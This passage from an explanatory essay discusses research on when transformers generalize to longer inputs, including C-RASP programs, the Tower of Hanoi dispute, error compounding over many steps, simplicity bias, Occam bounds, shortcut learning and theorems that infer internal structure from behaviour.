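Researchers have since made this conjecture precise with a related language called C-RASP, short for Counting RASP. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, and each line has a value at every position in the string. A line can check which symbol is at the current position. It can count the positions so far where an earlier line was true, add or subtract such counts, and compare the result with a fixed number. It can also combine earlier lines with "and", "or" and "not".

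Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a program for balanced brackets up to a nesting depth of four. Without the limit on depth, three lines are enough:

1. There are more closing than opening brackets so far.
2. Line 1 is false here and at every earlier position.
3. Line 2 is true, and there are as many opening as closing brackets so far.

The answer is the value of line 3 at the last position. For `())(()`, the program runs as follows:

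| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Line 1 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Line 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Line 3 | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

A transformer can carry out a C-RASP program because its attention can compare counts by averaging over the positions so far. Parity has no C-RASP program, because no line can test whether a count is odd. A program could compare the count with each odd number (1, 3 and so on), but the list of comparisons would have to grow with the string.

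The three lines for brackets work equally well on 10 symbols or 10,000, and none of them mentions a particular position. This is roughly why having a C-RASP program predicts success on longer strings. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof from 2025 about an idealized form of training, which always fits the training strings perfectly and prefers simple solutions. If a task has a C-RASP program, this training finds a solution that generalizes to longer strings once the training strings are long enough. Real training offers no such guarantee, so researchers have to test the prediction.

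Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, tested it on 125 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect far beyond the training lengths for languages that have a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols for those that don't.

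Very similar languages can differ in whether they have a C-RASP program. The language of strings made of the blocks `ab` and `bbaa` has one, but the language of strings made of `ab` and `aabb` doesn't. In the second language, the prefixes `a` and `aab` both have one more `a` than `b`, but another `a` may follow only the first. No combination of counts can always distinguish the two cases.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the settings for each language by accuracy on the longest test strings, and their main results come from the best run. The successes therefore show what training can achieve, which may be better than what it usually achieves. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even with the most favourable settings.

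Program length also matters. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one task is to accept a string if its number of 1s is even and no greater than some limit. With a limit of 100, this task has a C-RASP program, but the program has to list all 51 even numbers from 0 to 100 as separate cases. Transformers still fail to generalize on tasks like this. Checking whether a string has more than 100 1s takes only one comparison, with a seven-bit number. On thresholds of up to 64, models stayed at least 93.8% accurate on strings up to three times as long as those in training. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training strings needed grows at most exponentially with program length. This is only an upper bound, but it fits the difference between the two tasks.

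### How long the training strings must be

No algorithm can calculate in general how long the training strings must be for a model to learn a task at every length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this even for transformers with two layers.

No algorithm can calculate, for every size of C-RASP program, a length N such that any two programs of that size that agree on all strings of up to N symbols agree on every string. If one could, we could find out whether any two programs are equivalent by running both on all strings up to that length. We could then also find out whether any equation in whole numbers has a solution, because one can write a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that spell out a solution to it. To represent 3 × 2 = 6, for instance, a string can contain three x's and two blocks of three z's, and the program can check by counting that each block has the right length.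 If the equation has no solution, the program is equivalent to one that rejects everything. Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

The proof assumes that attention can average over any number of positions without rounding. If the model rounds there too, as real hardware does, a limit can be calculated, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts strings with exactly a million 1s can store that number in 20 bits, but no string shorter than a million symbols distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything.

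This makes it harder to answer the objection that Barman and colleagues took from Kripke, that a finite record of correct answers always fits some rule that fails later. A model's small size offers a partial reply. There are only finitely many programs of a given size, so there is some length such that any program of that size that is right up to it is also right beyond it. But nobody can calculate that length in general, and with rounding it can be far too large to test. These are worst cases, and for many particular tasks short training strings are enough.

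### Written steps and separate contexts

Writing out intermediate steps often lets models solve tasks they can't solve directly. For parity, Kraus and colleagues describe a program that writes E (even) and O (odd) in turn until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes E O E O, and the last letter is the answer. At each step it only has to compare counts and look at the previous letter.

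With unlimited written steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation that a computer can, but this means only that suitable weights exist. Kraus and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is fixed and C-RASP can express every step, the whole process solves only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input. Keeping track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements is probably not in TC⁰. On such problems, we shouldn't expect a model to generalize reliably to longer chains of steps than it saw in training.

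The difficulty comes from two operations, returning to a particular place in a long text and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Giving each place its own label solves the first problem. For the second, the model can record changes instead of values and compare counts to find the current value. If x starts at 0 and the record reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", x has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it is now 1. If the supply of labels can grow with the problem, a model using both methods can in theory learn to simulate any computer program at any length. In experiments, the two methods also improved generalization on parity, logical formulas and rearrangements.

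Another approach is to split a problem into subproblems. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model wrote all its steps in a single text. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. Both learned from the same calculations, with traces of up to 595 tokens.

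| Length of trace compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Single text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

A guessed digit would be right 10% of the time. The recursive model did worse only on the longest traces, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. Yang, Li and colleagues also prove that a model with a single text could imitate the recursive one with little extra machinery. The single-text model could therefore implement the right rule, but training could lead it to a shortcut, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the text that happened to match the answer in the training examples.

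### Whether failure shows that there is no general procedure

Failures like these suggest an argument against inferring too much from a model's successes. A general procedure works at every length, so a model that fails beyond a certain length must lack one and have only something that works over a limited range.

The argument assumes that a system with a general procedure never makes mistakes in carrying it out, but people do. Someone who gets 99.9% of columns right when adding by hand will get a 1,000-digit sum right only about 37% of the time, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. Linguists make a similar allowance when they distinguish competence from performance.

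If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ:

| Chance that one step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with accuracy p on each step can complete a task of up to ln s / ln p steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 6,930 at 99.99%. A small improvement in accuracy on each step can therefore look like a completely new ability on long tasks.

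A steady decline in accuracy doesn't show that a system has a general procedure, however. The accuracy of the two-column rule for carries also falls steadily as sums get longer. Someone who used the full carrying procedure and slipped in 0.45% of columns would get almost exactly the same scores on sums of 100 and 1,000 digits. To distinguish the two, we have to look at the mistakes themselves:

| | Rule tied to the training lengths | Two-column rule | Full procedure with random slips |
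|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer random sums | collapses just past the training lengths | falls steadily | falls steadily |
| Where the mistakes are | in sums that are too long | where a carry crosses two or more columns that add up to 9 | in any column |
| Long sums without such carries | wrong | right | wrong as often as other sums |
| Repeated attempts at one sum | the same failure | the same mistake | mistakes in different places |

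In the experiment with expressions, the two models failed in different ways. If a model scores 99.6% on traces about three quarters as long as the training limit, and its only errors are slips at a constant rate, it should score about 99.3% at 1.4 times the limit. The recursive model scored 99.3% at that length, which fits a general procedure with occasional slips. The model with a single text scored 24.5%, so its rule must have depended on something specific to the shorter traces.

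### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public dispute in June 2025 about what failures on long tasks show. It tested models that write out long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

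Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but models began to fail at around eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models don't develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

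In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests were at fault. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000, and some models wrote that they would stop early to keep the answer short. In River Crossing, another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and the versions with six or more pairs had no solution. Lawsen also pointed out that a model with 99.9% accuracy per token has almost no chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

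The objections about output limits and unsolvable puzzles were justified, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest puzzles from a revised version. But the main result still holds, because models failed well within the output limits. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move around move 40.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain this result either. If half of all eight-disk attempts went wrong by move 40, each move would be right 98.3% of the time, and Claude should have solved only 58% of the five-disk puzzles. It solved nearly all of them. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, even though the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten. So the same opening moves seem to have become less reliable when there were more disks, which wouldn't happen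 if Claude were carrying out a general procedure equally well each time.

River Crossing is an even clearer case. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, and models mostly failed. Models would have to get each move wrong about a quarter of the time for slips alone to push the success rate below 5%, so the problem was evidently finding a plan. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples.

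Turning off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1 didn't prevent the collapse, so random token choice wasn't the cause. But a model that always writes its most probable token can still write the wrong one.

One transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows such a failure. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to move seven disks, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, but its next move took disk 5 from the first peg, although it had already moved that disk away at move 16. It continued with invalid moves and at move 63 reported that the puzzle was solved. The model had failed to track the disks' positions, and a correct rule for choosing moves can't repair that. The stopping point may be related to the six-disk puzzle, which takes 63 moves.

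Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000. The models could therefore state the general procedure even when they couldn't carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could have recalled one. Also, a computer makes the moves by running the program, so a correct solution is evidence about the model and the computer together.

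### Very long calculations

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model doesn't have to find a plan. It receives a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models they tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

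Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones or with deliberate mistakes. With a correct record, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. They made more new mistakes as the record contained more old ones, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. So the length of the task didn't make the large models fail over this range. They seem to have treated their own earlier mistakes as a pattern to continue, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

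Prompting models to write out their reasoning before each answer didn't solve this problem. Models trained to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also add many more numbers in a single turn. The table gives the longest sums that models could complete at least 80% of the time, and the error rates that would produce this result if errors were independent.

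| Model | Steps | Implied rate of slips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models failed to add more than about six numbers at once. These results make it hard to argue that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi reflects a general inability to follow a procedure for hundreds of steps. But they don't show that the remaining mistakes are random slips. Taking the most common answer from several attempts should help a great deal with random slips, but Sinha and colleagues found that it helped only slightly. A long sum is also easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because the numbers can be added in any order or in groups.

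The formula pⁿ assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects 99% of those mistakes, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing correctly rises from 69 to about 6,930. Models that can run programs can also use them to check their work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks that the best models completed half of the time was doubling about every seven months, as Sinha and colleagues report. Success on long tasks is strong evidence that the whole system can follow a long procedure, but weaker evidence about what the weights compute, since the system may also rely on written notes and outside programs.

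## Whether training favours simple solutions

Different rules can agree on all the training data and on every test run so far, so correct answers alone don't show which rule a system uses. Premise 5 of the argument from finite weights is meant to address this problem. The premise is that training finds solutions that exploit regularities through reusable parts. The usual reason for believing it is that training tends to produce simple functions rather than complicated ones that fit the data equally well, which researchers call simplicity bias.

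### Many rules for the same data

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict what it returns for 0. The other 16 inputs have 19 possible outputs each, so 19^16 functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly one in 19 of them returns 0 for 0, one in 19 returns 1, and so on. If we considered all these functions equally likely, the three examples would not help us predict the output for 0.

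Most people would guess that the function simply returns its input. But the data also fit

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at the three known inputs, so the formula gives the right answers there, but for 0 it gives 9.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method, averaged over all possible functions, does better than guessing on inputs it hasn't seen. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is also a learning problem. Any network that generalizes must therefore favour some functions before it sees any data.

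### Networks that can fit noise

Classical theory explains generalization by the limits on what a model can fit. If a model can represent only a few functions, none of them is likely to fit thousands of examples by luck, so a function that does fit them will probably also do well on new examples.

An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 showed that this explanation doesn't work for large neural networks. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes it in detail. Zhang and colleagues took a standard collection of labelled pictures and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might have the label "truck". This left no pattern connecting pictures to labels, but ordinary image classifiers still fitted the training labels almost perfectly. They could only guess the labels of new pictures. With the original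 labels, the same networks fitted the training pictures and also did well on new ones.

Training can reach more than a small part of what a network could represent, because a network restricted to a few functions could not have fitted the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three techniques that developers use to discourage memorization, including weight decay and dropout. Networks trained this way on the real labels did slightly worse on new pictures, but still very well.

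So a network can be large enough to memorize its training data and still generalize, as Song and Ye's small transformers did on modular division. Once a network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, making it larger often reduces its errors on new data, a pattern known as double descent. Limited capacity therefore can't be the whole reason networks generalize. The data must contain regularities, since the same networks failed to generalize when the labels were random, and something must lead training to functions that use those regularities.

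### Sampling random networks

Some researchers think the preference for simple solutions comes from how networks are built, before any training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use "parameter-function map" to mean the correspondence between a network's weights and the function it computes. If we choose weights at random, some functions will come up far more often than others.

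A rough calculation shows why random networks might be more likely to compute simple functions. Suppose each weight can take 16 values. If a function requires particular values for 10 weights and the rest don't matter, a random network computes it with probability 1/16^10, or 2^−40. If it requires particular values for 50 weights, the probability is 2^−200.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied this with functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs and estimated its complexity, K(f), by how well a method related to zip compression could shorten that string. They then drew random weights 100 million times for networks with 10 layers. The probability P(f) of getting a function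 f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, in line with a bound from the earlier work:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function may still be rare. Valle-Pérez and colleagues also point out that the theory behind the bound describes what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a given map is biased. The evidence that networks have the bias comes from sampling.

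Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias causes generalization by weakening it in some networks. They drew those networks' initial weights from a wider range, which makes complicated functions more common. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well, while those with the weaker bias fitted the training half just as well but made many more mistakes on the other half. Both kinds did badly when the target was very complex.

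Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to make a simple solution likely, because there are so many more complicated functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a bias of 2^−K cancels the growth and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely. If the bias is only 2^−0.8K, functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50, and training will usually find a complicated one.

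Although training doesn't draw weights at random, Mingard and colleagues could largely predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks found by combining the random-sampling probabilities with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. Starting from a wider range of weights made generalization worse in image classifiers too. This is good evidence that the bias exists and matters in networks of this type. These networks were much smaller than language models and had no attention, and Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which training itself introduces.

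### Insensitive functions and small weights

In 2022 Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for a similar bias in transformers. They measured sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For seven-bit inputs, a function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, a majority vote has about 2.2, and a random function has 3.5 on average. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of low sensitivity, and that training also tends to lead to such functions.

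A function with a short description can still have high sensitivity, which is the kind of complexity that matters for transformers. A two-state automaton can compute parity, but parity has the highest possible sensitivity, 7 out of 7, because flipping any one of the seven input bits changes the output. This is consistent with the difficulty transformers have with it.

A result from November 2026 connects a common training technique to description length directly. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that run the same layer in a loop for as long as they need, with weights stored at a fixed precision. The weight norm is a measure of the total size of the weights, and weight decay pushes it down. Musat proves that, for functions of high complexity, the smallest norm with which such a network can compute a function f is proportional to

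K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is now the Kolmogorov complexity of f.

The proof works in both directions. At fixed precision, a non-zero weight can't be arbitrarily small, so a small norm means few non-zero weights. One can turn a network with N non-zero weights into a program by listing each weight's position, which takes about log₂ N bits per weight. Conversely, one can store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and add a small fixed circuit to read and run it. A program of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 non-zero weights.

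A network that fitted its data with the smallest possible norm would therefore be close to the best two-part code for that data, but the proof doesn't show that training finds this network. Musat also examined whether random weights favour short programs in very wide looped networks, and the partial answer was discouraging. If the weights are independent, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. Weight decay also can't be the only explanation for generalization, since Zhang and colleagues' classifiers generalized without it.

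### Simple classes and simple rules

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how researchers use the word "simple" in these explanations. Classical learning theory proves that a model's results on its training data are a good guide to its results on new data if the model comes from a small enough class, whether or not the members of that class are simple. The theory gives the same guarantee to both classes in Ebtekar and colleagues' example: the 361 straight-line functions of the form ax + b, and the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, one of which is the odd formula that gives 9 for 0.

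A class of functions can also be large even if each function in it looks simple. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the right choice of α can split any number of suitably placed points into two groups in any way.

According to the new explanations, training instead picks a simple individual function from an enormous class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a function's simplicity depends on the language we use to describe it, and they know of no theorem comparable to the classical one that connects this kind of simplicity to generalization. In their view, calling this "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

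The dependence on programming language is a serious problem for small examples. Kolmogorov complexity can differ between languages by a constant, and that constant can easily exceed 128 bits, the full length of one of Mingard and colleagues' functions. For any one of those functions, we can design a language that describes it in one bit. Ebtekar and colleagues point out more generally that any set of preferences among functions counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives the preferred functions the shortest descriptions.

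However, there is a standard theorem about individual rules, often called an Occam bound. Yang, Li and colleagues use it in their paper on recursive models. Before seeing any data, we assign each rule f a description length ℓ(f) in bits, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. We then draw n examples independently from some source and choose the shortest rule that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

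(ℓ(f) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples, this gives an error rate of at most 0.7%, with 99% confidence.

The proof uses the fact that a rule with an error rate above ε gets all n random examples right with probability less than e^(−εn). For each rule f, we choose ε so that this bound equals δ × 2^(−ℓ(f)). The numbers 2^(−ℓ(f)) add up to at most 1 over all rules, so the probability that any rule gets every example right despite having an error rate above its ε is at most δ.

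This theorem shows that a short description can support a guarantee for a particular rule, even if the class of possible rules is enormous. Enlarging the class weakens the guarantee only a little, because making it a million times bigger adds only about 20 bits to each rule's description. The theorem doesn't require the world to be simple.

But the bound holds for every language we choose in advance, because the proof relies only on the fact that few rules can have short descriptions. We could even choose a language that makes the odd formula short, but then probably no short rule would fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this kind are useful only if a rule that is short in the chosen language does fit, which is an assumption about the learning problem. For example, fitting 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes a rule of about 166,000 bits. The bound is uninformative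 in this case because its upper limit on the error rate is more than 200%.

So the bound answers the complaint that the simplicity of an individual rule has no provable connection to generalization, but it doesn't explain why real data have short rules in the languages that suit neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations: that the world is simple, that people collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns, or that particular kinds of data, such as photographs, have a structure that happens to suit networks. They don't endorse any of them, and note that human organization explains little about text from the internet, which nobody arranged in this way.

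Ebtekar and colleagues offer a principled choice of language, in which a description may refer to anything we can already look up, such as existing software and data. They prove that a predictor based on such descriptions can do much worse than a rival only if the rival contains extra information about the data. In their small example, after one data point we could have proposed the function that returns its input, but we needed all three to construct the odd formula, which is a good reason to distrust the formula. But their ideal predictor can't be computed, and they have only preliminary evidence that networks approximate it.

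When we argue from behaviour to structure, we can observe that a model succeeds, and we want to know which of the successful rules training found. We don't need to explain why simple rules succeed. It still matters that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, because the network's design and training method set the relevant language. We need to know that the functions a transformer learns easily are ones it computes with reusable parts, which a general preference for simplicity doesn't establish.

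### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A preference for simple rules can also lead a model to the wrong regularity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested when this happens. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digits were red or green, and the pictures came from two sources. Red meant 5 or more in one source, and green did in the other.

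In the first set-up, three quarters of the pictures came from one source, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the shape of the digit always gave it. In the second set-up, the sources were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also gave 15% of the digits the wrong label and coloured them to match that label. Each picture had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels in one of 50 patterns specific to its source. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify a picture's source, use it to interpret the colour, and predict every label, including the wrong ones.

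A learner that minimizes description length picks the rule that takes the fewest bits in total to encode both the rule and the labels. The table illustrates this with invented lengths of 100 bits for the colour rule, 5,000 for the shape rule and 25,000 for the watermark rule. The number of bits per label follows from how often each rule is right.

| Rule | Total bits for 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
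|---|---|---|---|
| First set-up: colour | 900 | 8,200 | 81,200 |
| First set-up: shape | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Second set-up: shape | 5,600 | 11,100 | 66,000 |
| Second set-up: watermark and colour | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

In the first set-up, the learner uses the colour shortcut when it has few examples and switches to shape when it has more. In the second, it starts with shape and switches to the watermarks as it gets more examples. More data therefore improves the rule in the first set-up but makes it worse in the second, because a rule based on memorized watermarks fails on pictures from a new source.

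Real networks followed the same pattern. When Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually rather than all at once, as the ideal learner does. The networks were small, with two hidden layers and no attention.

The researchers measured the length of each rule by prequential coding, which here depends on how quickly a network of the same type learned the rule when no other was available. The experiment therefore shows that networks prefer rules they can learn from few examples, unless another rule saves enough bits in encoding the labels. It is weaker evidence that networks prefer rules that are short in a language independent of the network.

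If language models make the same trade-off, it depends on how often a task occurs in training, not on the size of the whole training text. A model might then learn a robust rule for common tasks and a shortcut for rare ones. The single-text model that Yang, Li and colleagues trained also seems to have learned a shortcut. Their version of the Occam bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, and two rules with equal guarantees can disagree on examples from anywhere else.

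*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve and engineers have struggled with it for decades, a trivial solution probably relies on superficial features of the training data. The paper therefore uses a small network to detect shortcuts, assuming that whatever a weak network can exploit is probably a shortcut. This advice is sensible for recognising objects in photographs, but it applies less well to tasks such as addition, where we know a short general procedure exists.

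### Simple functions and simple mechanisms

Most of this evidence concerns which function a network computes, not how the network computes it. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's list of outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score whatever happens inside them.

A preference for simple functions can't favour one network over another that computes the same function. For example, a network can return the first of seven bits with one neuron that reads that bit. Another network could do so with a lookup table of 64 neurons, each of which responds to just one of the 64 inputs that begin with 1.

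A preference among weight settings could lead training to simple solutions. The table needs hundreds of non-zero weights and the single neuron only a few, so weight decay should favour the neuron. Sampling weights at random gives less reason to expect a tidy mechanism. If a function depends on only a few of a network's weights, the others can take any values, so most networks that compute it will contain a lot of disorder that doesn't affect the outputs.

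Even the smallest possible weights wouldn't guarantee a mechanism that suits the task. The network in Musat's proof stores a program as a pattern of zeros and runs it on a general-purpose circuit. It reuses parts, because the same circuit executes every step. But someone who examined its weights would find a compressed program and the circuit that runs it, and might not find any state that represents a carry or a bracket depth until the program was running.

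## Theorems that derive internal structure from behaviour

Simplicity bias can make reusable parts likely but can't guarantee them. A few theorems derive facts about a system's internal structure from its behaviour, without assuming anything about training. They bring the inference closest to a proof, but each applies only to certain kinds of system.

### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the oldest of these theorems in the 1950s. It concerns finite automata, whose only memory is their current state. Suppose two beginnings of a string are followed by the same continuation, and only one of the completed strings is correct. An automaton that classifies both correctly must be in different states after the two beginnings. Otherwise it would give the same answer for both strings, and one answer would be wrong.

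A small example is the language of balanced bracket strings with at most two levels of nesting. The table shows whether a string belongs to the language, given how it begins and how it continues.

| Beginning | Nothing more | `)` | `))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | no | no |
| `(` | no | yes | no |
| `((` | no | no | yes |
| `)` | no | no | no |

No two rows are the same, so any automaton for this language needs at least four states. Four are enough, because every other beginning allows the same continuations as one of these. For instance, `()(` allows the same continuations as `(`. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that, in general, the smallest automaton for a language has exactly one state for each class of beginnings that allow the same continuations. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton can recognise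 the language.

Without the limit on nesting, each further opening bracket creates a new class, so no finite automaton can check balance at every length. The same reasoning works over a finite range. An automaton that is right on all strings of up to 40 brackets needs at least 22 states, one for each depth from 0 to 20 and one for prefixes that no continuation can balance.

A lookup table meets this minimum, since it can have a separate state for every beginning. The theorem is much more informative when the automaton's size is also limited. There are about two million possible beginnings of up to 20 brackets, so an automaton with only 1,000 states must reuse states across many of them. Two beginnings can share a state only if they have the same depth or are both beyond repair. The states therefore also track the subject matter, because they carry information about depth and the automaton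 has nothing else to base its later answers on. So for automata, correct behaviour and limited size together establish three of the four conclusions people draw from behaviour. They don't establish the particular algorithm, because the automaton might have one state for depth 3 or fifty, and the theorem doesn't determine how it gets from one state to the next.

Most of this does not apply to transformers. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so it can recompute the depth at each position. Its state, in the theorem's sense, is everything that later steps can use. This state grows with the text, so a long input never forces the transformer to give two different beginnings the same state.

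The theorem can still suggest tests of a transformer's outputs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) includes a test of whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer trained on artificial games of the board game Othello scored 0.98 out of 1. Another, trained on real tournament games, scored 0.00. The second transformer's outputs depended on how the game had reached a position, so they don't support the idea that it relied on a single record of the board.

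### Recovering an environment from an agent's choices

Theorems about agents, which choose actions to achieve goals, have a long history too. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically. It could take the same action in every state without modelling the system.

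Richens and colleagues prove a more definite result. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can observe the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. It chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The theorem assumes that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can find out what the agent would do for different goals can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

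√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This estimate is what they mean by a world model. It allows someone to predict how the environment will respond to actions.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose pushing a stuck door opens it 30% of the time, and the door closes again after each attempt. The agent has to push the door ten times and can choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The agent commits to a goal with its first action, for example by pressing a left or right button.

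The door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice and a 35% chance of opening more than three times. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. It would switch at this point only if the door's probability of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.35, so we can infer from its choices that the probability lies in that range. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to 0.296–0.306. The agent's first action shows which bet it prefers, so we never have to watch it push the door.

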